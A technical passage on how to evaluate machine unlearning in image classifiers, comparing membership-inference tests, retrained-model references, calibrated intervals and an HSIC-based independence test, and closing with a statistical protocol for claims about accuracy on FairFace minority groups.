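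Hayes and colleagues trained 256 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, then made each network separately forget 40 different sets of 200 images from one class, which gave 10,240 unlearned models. Before unlearning, both U-LiRA and an ordinary membership test were right more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After unlearning with SCRUB or L1-sparse, the ordinary test's accuracy fell below 60%, but U-LiRA's stayed above 70%. The networks were trained without the usual random changes to the images and reached only 73% test accuracy, so they had probably memorised more than a well-trained network would.

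Every method tested also made a minority of the removed images easier to detect than they were before unlearning. SCRUB and L1-sparse did the same to more than half of the images that nobody had asked to remove, perhaps because both methods train further on the retained set.

But the two tests ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) relies on this to justify using tests that take little compute to measure whether a change improves a method. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but a low score on such a test doesn't show that little leakage remains.

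*Learning with Unlearning* (2026) compared the two kinds of test on three datasets, using 54 combinations of method and setting for each. The ordinary test showed less leakage than U-LiRA in 48, 48 and 53 of the 54 combinations. When the removal request covered individual CIFAR-10 images, no method clearly differed under U-LiRA from the original model, which had forgotten nothing.

The largest exception was the removal of a whole class, where U-LiRA's AUC was 50.6%, about chance, while the ordinary test's was 68.6%. The ordinary test may have detected differences between the removed class and the rest of the data that would also exist in a retrained model. A weak test can therefore raise false alarms as well as miss leakage.

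*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* corrects a flaw in U-LiRA. Unlearning changes a model's outputs on all sorts of images, including ones it never trained on, so an unlearned model can differ from a retrained one for reasons unrelated to the example under test. The paper's own test, RULI, adds a third set of models, which never trained on the example $z$ but went through the same unlearning procedure for other examples. It then calculates two ratios from a model's output $o$:

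$$\Lambda(z) = \frac{p(o \mid z \text{ trained on, then unlearned})}{p(o \mid z \text{ never trained on, others unlearned})},$$

$$\Psi(z) = \frac{p(o \mid z \text{ trained on, then unlearned})}{p(o \mid \text{retrained without } z)} .$$

The ratio $\Lambda$ measures whether the example itself left a trace, and $\Psi$ measures whether the unlearned model behaves like a retrained one on that example.

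The researchers first tuned every unlearning method until its accuracy on the retained, forget and test sets matched that of retraining, but leakage remained. When the unlearning method was based on raising the loss on the forget set, RULI identified at least 20% of the targeted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images while wrongly flagging only 1% of the unseen ones. Random guessing with the same false-positive rate would have identified 1% of the targeted images.

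In the hardest setting, the images to be forgotten were a mix of highly memorised and easy ones. Stronger methods protected the memorised images fairly well when only those had to be forgotten, but did worse on the mixture. The researchers suspect that averaging the updates over both kinds makes them too weak for the images that need them most. A FairFace forget set that combined a few older faces with many younger ones could have had the same problem.

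Of the tests described here, RULI could give the most direct evidence about those older people. For one removed photograph, the ratio $\Lambda$ would compare SCRUB models that had trained on it with SCRUB models that never had, after both had unlearned the group's other removed photographs. Both kinds of model would have nearly the same general skill on the group, so a reliable difference would have to come from that photograph. This would confirm incomplete forgetting for that person, which group test accuracy cannot do. The ratio $\Psi$ would also reflect general skill, so it would probably add little to the evidence from the 25-point gap.

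The compute required would be considerable but not prohibitive. RULI's image experiments used 90 extra models, but De Min and colleagues' networks are small and train for only 30 epochs.

A clean result on $\Lambda$ would help refute the charge against SCRUB, but only for individual photographs. A few hundred photographs could each leave a trace too faint to detect and still together raise accuracy on the group. Measuring that joint effect requires models that never trained on any of them, and therefore requires retraining.

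## How precise the retrained reference is, and evaluation without it

Two retraining runs on the same retained set give slightly different models, because some of the starting weights, the order of the images and often their cropping are random. The real reference is therefore a distribution of models. Tu and colleagues warn that direct comparisons with retrained models are often unreliable because measures such as the distance between two models' weights are sensitive to this randomness.

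### How a small forget set blurs the reference

At an unlearning ratio of 0.1 on Waterbirds, De Min and colleagues removed five images of waterbirds on land. Plain retraining averaged 46.7% forget accuracy over three runs, with a standard deviation of 24.9 points. Accuracy on five images must be a multiple of 20%, and the only three scores that fit both figures are 20%, 40% and 80%, so the retrained models got one, two and four images right.

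SCRUB averaged 53.3% on the same test, or eight correct answers out of fifteen, compared with seven for retraining. That difference in forget accuracy is too small to judge forgetting by. Group test accuracy was much steadier. Plain retraining scored 57.4% on unseen waterbirds on land, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, and SCRUB scored 44.3%, so SCRUB clearly harmed accuracy on this group.

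The noise also affects the average gap score. If two independent runs come from the same normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the average absolute difference between them is $2s/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $1.13s$. Applying this to all six metrics of the reweighted reference gives an expected score of about 89 for a perfect unlearning method. The approximate methods in this test scored between 81 and 93, so some scored higher than a perfect method would be expected to. The estimate of 89 is too low if the random seed also determined which five images De Min and colleagues removed, because part of the spread would then come from the choice of images, which would affect both models in a run equally.

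The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs, in per cent, for both kinds of retraining.

| Test | Plain: forget accuracy | Plain: group test accuracy | Reweighted: forget accuracy | Reweighted: group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 0.1 | 46.7 ± 24.9 | 57.4 ± 2.9 | 46.7 ± 24.9 | 57.6 ± 4.8 |
| Waterbirds, 0.5 | 52.4 ± 8.9 | 49.4 ± 1.6 | 59.5 ± 11.8 | 51.6 ± 6.0 |
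| Waterbirds, 0.9 | 41.3 ± 5.7 | 41.7 ± 3.9 | 41.3 ± 2.5 | 43.0 ± 2.9 |
| CelebA, 0.9 | 20.2 ± 1.0 | 25.4 ± 1.9 | 33.6 ± 1.1 | 35.9 ± 1.9 |
| FairFace, 0.9 | 38.5 ± 1.8 | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 53.6 ± 1.2 | 53.9 ± 0.7 |

On CelebA and FairFace, the two references are many standard deviations apart, so the choice between them matters far more than the noise. On Waterbirds, three runs aren't enough to tell them apart at any ratio.

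Three runs are also too few to measure the spread itself. The true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. To allow for this, a tester can calculate a range that should contain 95% of further retrained models. With $K$ retrained models whose scores have mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the range is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{K-1}\, s\, \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{K}} ,$$

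where $t_{K-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution and grows when there are few runs. Here $s$ should divide by $K-1$. De Min and colleagues' 24.9 divides by three, so their standard deviations need to be about 22% larger for this purpose.

For African Americans aged 20 to 29 in FairFace, at a ratio of 0.9, the range for plain retraining is about 24% to 50%. SCRUB's average of 48.7% is within this range, but L1-sparse's 51.0% and MIU's 56.8% are above it. If ten retrained models had the same mean and spread, the range would narrow to about 31% to 43%, and SCRUB would be above it too.

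### An interval from ten retrained models

*Erased, but Not Gone*, from June 2026, applies the same idea to a network's internal features. The researchers trained ten ResNet-18 networks, each with a different seed, on CIFAR-10 with one class removed. They compared seven approximate methods with these networks on six measures.

Two of the measures use centred kernel alignment, the similarity score that Kim and colleagues used on ImageNet, once for images of the removed class and once for the retained classes. Two more concern the direction in which the features move. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the features that a model with weights $\theta$ computes for image $x$. For a set of images $S$, the average movement away from the original model $\theta_o$ is

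$$\Delta^S(\theta) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \big(h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_o}(x)\big).$$

The measure is the cosine of the angle between $\Delta^S$ for the unlearned model and $\Delta^S$ for a retrained one. It equals 1 if both moved in the same direction, 0 if the movements are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The last two measures split the features of the removed class into the part along the direction of retraining and the rest, then calculate the similarity of each part.

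The calibration works as follows:

1. The researchers calculate each measure for every pair of retrained networks, which shows how much properly retrained networks differ from one another.
2. They draw ten networks at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and build an interval from the pairs in that draw.
3. They check whether the model under test falls outside the interval.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times and record how often the model falls outside.

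A rate of at least 95% counts as a detected mismatch, and a rate of at most 5% counts as no detection. Rates in between are inconclusive. As a control, the researchers applied the same procedure to another retrained network that they had not used to build the intervals.

The table gives the rates, in per cent, for this control and two of the methods. POUR-P edits the features of the last hidden layer directly.

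| Measure | Interval for retrained networks | Control | SCRUB | POUR-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, removed class | 0.777–0.836 | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Similarity, retained classes | 0.914–0.936 | 0.1 | 100 | 67.4 |
| Direction, removed class | 0.934–0.960 | 18.0 | 99.2 | 100 |
| Direction, retained classes | 0.439–0.654 | 2.0 | 100 | 94.0 |
| Similarity along the direction of retraining | 0.654–0.793 | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
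| Similarity in all other directions | 0.767–0.835 | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |

The other five methods fell outside on all six measures every time. The control passed on five and was inconclusive on one, so even a properly retrained network doesn't always pass every measure. With only one control, the rate of false alarms is uncertain. Leaving out each of the ten networks in turn would give a better estimate with almost no extra work.

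The mismatches are real, but they don't measure how much a model remembers. A linear probe trained on SCRUB's features recognised 46.0% of the removed class, close to the 45.1% for a retrained network. A probe on POUR-P's features recognised 83.4%, the highest of the seven methods, although POUR-P came closest to retraining on the six measures. Part of SCRUB's mismatch comes from the retained classes, whose features it moved more than four times as far as retraining did, in a largely unrelated or even opposing direction.

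The researchers also tried to bring the removed class back by training on five of its images. Seven of the ten retrained networks reached 90% accuracy on unseen images of the class, after 44 to 48 passes through those five images. SSD, another approximate method, took 25 to 35 passes and kept much higher accuracy on the other classes, which suggests that some useful structure remained. SCRUB needed only four or five passes, but its accuracy on the other classes fell to zero, so it had probably just learned to give the same answer for every image. Amnesiac never recovered the class in three attempts, even though a mismatch was detected on all six measures.

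Training the ten reference networks took just under an hour (3,519 seconds) on one A100 graphics processor, so computing time is not a good reason to omit repeated retraining from experiments of this size. However, the calibrated results cover only the removal of a whole class from CIFAR-10. The tests on larger datasets and other networks used a single retrained reference. The average movement of a class would also be too coarse a measure for the removal of individual photographs.

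### Why a result inside the interval proves little

*Erased, but Not Gone* treats its test as one-sided. Falling outside the interval shows that a model differs from retrained models on that measure, but a model inside it might still differ in some other way that the test did not detect.

For example, the original network had forgotten nothing, yet its similarity to retrained networks on the retained classes averaged 0.916, just inside the interval of 0.914 to 0.936. On the removed class, its similarity was only 0.580, far outside. A tester who measured only the retained classes would have missed the difference.

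Retraining fewer models widens the range given by the t-distribution formula, so a developer who retrains only three times makes the test easier to pass. To support a claim that an unlearned model matches retraining, the developer should choose in advance how large a difference is acceptable, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit.

### Testing whether a subset looks unseen

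Retraining a large model even once may take too much compute. If the deletion concerns only data used for fine-tuning, a developer can repeat the fine-tuning from the same base model without that data, as *Erased, but Not Gone* suggests. This doesn't help with data from the original training. Tu and colleagues offer an approximation of their attacker test that takes less compute, called the SWAP test, whose results stayed stable across random seeds and dataset sizes. A developer could therefore test an unlearning method on a smaller scale first, though that wouldn't directly show how well the method works on the large model.

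*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, from March 2026, proposes a test that needs only the finished model and some reference data. The reasoning is that training examples all helped to shape the same weights, so the model's outputs for them should share a statistical trace that unseen examples lack. The test has five steps:

1. The tester draws a target subset from the forget set, typically 1,000 images, and two reference subsets of the same size, one from the retained set and one from the test set.
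2. The tester splits each subset into two halves and records the model's outputs or internal features for every image.
3. The tester calculates how strongly the two halves depend on each other, shuffling the second half 200 times to get 200 values per subset.
4. If the target's 200 values look more like those of the test images than those of the retained images, the tester labels the target "unseen".
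5. The tester repeats this for 100 target subsets and reports the share labelled unseen.

The dependence measure in step 3 is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion,

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(KHLH),$$

where $n$ is the number of images in each half. The matrix $K$ holds the similarity between every two outputs in the first half, $L$ does the same for the second half, and $H$ subtracts averages. The value is high when images with similar outputs in the first half are paired with images that also resemble each other in the second.

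The researchers first checked the test on retrained models, where they knew the right answer. With subsets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18, the test separated seen from unseen subsets with an F1 score of 0.95 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. With 400 images, the score fell to between 0.86 and 0.88, and on a different network it was as low as 0.45.

They then applied the test to four approximate methods. The table shows the results after the removal of a random tenth of CIFAR-10.

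| Method | Forget accuracy (%) | Membership-attack success | Subsets labelled unseen, from outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retraining | 93.3 | 0.30 | 87.0 |
| Random labelling | 98.6 | 0.29 | 84.0 |
| SalUn | 98.5 | 0.29 | 52.4 |
| L1-sparse | 90.6 | 0.42 | 50.8 |
| Unroll | 99.2 | 0.30 | 3.0 |

Unroll's membership score was the closest to retraining, but the new test labelled only 3% of its forget subsets as unseen. The paper concludes that Unroll would have wrongly passed under existing scores. That is true of the membership score, although random labelling and SalUn were only 0.01 further from retraining, well within the noise. Forget accuracy, however, already showed the problem, since Unroll classified 99.2% of the removed images correctly, compared with 93.3% for the retrained model.

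Unroll's rate was below 5% when the forget set was 5% or 10% of the data. At 20%, it was 24.4% from the outputs and 7.0% from the features, although the paper describes the rate as below 5% throughout. Both figures are still far below the rates of over 99% for retraining.

A more basic doubt concerns what the test measures. Each shuffle pairs the two halves at random, which destroys any relation between particular images. Averaged over all possible shuffles, the criterion equals

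$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(HKH)\,\mathrm{Tr}(HLH)}{(n-1)^3}.$$

Each factor in the numerator depends on only one half and grows as the outputs in that half spread further apart. The test therefore seems to detect mainly how spread out a model's outputs are. This spread may still separate seen from unseen images, because networks tend to be more confident about their training data and confident outputs lie further apart.

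But a method that only lowers a model's confidence could then pass. This might explain why the test labelled 84% of random labelling's subsets as unseen, even though that method's forget accuracy was more than five points above retraining's. The L1-sparse result is also hard to interpret, because on that model the test separated known seen and unseen subsets with an F1 score of only 0.62.

The test is also a poor fit for the FairFace minority groups because it assumes a forget set drawn at random. Photographs from one group would probably give similar outputs whether or not the model had trained on them, so the reference subsets would have to come from the same group. These groups probably have about 32 test photographs in total, far fewer than the 400 images in the smallest subsets tested.

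### Similarity to the original model

Another way to avoid retraining is to compare an unlearned model's features with those of the original model, which is always available. High similarity could mean that the method has changed very little. Kim and colleagues found some support for this on ImageNet when they applied unlearning methods either to all layers of a network or to its last layer alone. Several methods produced similar features and accuracies either way, so they apparently worked mostly by changing the last layer.

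Low similarity to the original model is harder to interpret. In the same experiments, SalUn, random labelling and a method that raises the loss on the forget set produced features that barely resembled those of either the original or the retrained model. These methods had damaged the features, but a proxy that rewarded distance from the original would have ranked them highly.

There is also no fixed level of similarity that a successful method should reach. A retrained model can stay close to the original if it can learn the same things from the retained images as from the removed ones, as with the hardest forget sets that Fan and colleagues found. Retraining should change the features more when the original model learned something distinctive from the removed images. As a proxy, similarity to the original can show that a method changed the features very little, but determining whether it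 should have changed them more requires a retrained model.

### A protocol for a claim about a minority group

A researcher needs enough models and enough people in the test set to claim that an unlearned model keeps more accuracy on a minority group than retraining would. The numbers below follow from standard formulas and are a reasonable minimum, not an established rule.

1. Choose the groups, the unlearning ratio and the smallest difference that matters before looking at any results. If a striking group emerges from a search through many, repeat the experiment on it with new seeds.
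2. Train at least ten models with plain retraining and ten with reweighted retraining. With three models, the 95% range extends 5.0 standard deviations on either side of the mean. With five it extends 3.0, with ten 2.4 and with thirty 2.1, so most of the gain comes from the first ten.
3. Run each unlearning method at least ten times, starting from a different original model each time. Runs that share an original model also share its peculiarities.
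4. Collect enough unseen test photographs from each group. For two accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a margin of error $w$, the number needed is roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{w^2}.$$

5. Calculate the interval for the difference by resampling both models and photographs. Draw each with replacement, recalculate the difference in accuracy, repeat this 10,000 times and keep the middle 95% of the results.
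6. Report forget accuracy for each group separately, along with the number of removed photographs. If a group lost only a handful, repeat the experiment with other forget sets of the same size.

For accuracies of 56.25% and 31.25%, the formula in step 4 gives about 180 photographs for a margin of 10 points and about 710 for a margin of 5. Both are far more than the 32 or so photographs probably used for the FairFace result. Smaller samples than the formula gives may be enough if the two models tend to fail on the same photographs. The resampling in step 5 accounts for this if it uses the same photographs for both models in each draw.

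Both references are needed to distinguish memory from the effect of the group's share of the training data. If an unlearned model is more accurate than the plainly retrained model but not the reweighted one, restoring the group's share would be enough to produce its accuracy, so the excess is weak evidence of memory. An excess over both is harder to explain without residual influence and would justify the more demanding tests on individual photographs. A model that scores below both has lost accuracy that the retained data could support. For the comparison with reweighted retraining, the researcher should also run the unlearning method with reweighting, so that both models train on the group's photographs equally often.

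SCRUB needs one more control because it trains further on the retained photographs. Some of the retrained models should train for ten more epochs on the same photographs, at SCRUB's learning rate. If their accuracy on the minority groups rises towards 56.25%, extra training accounts for at least part of SCRUB's advantage.
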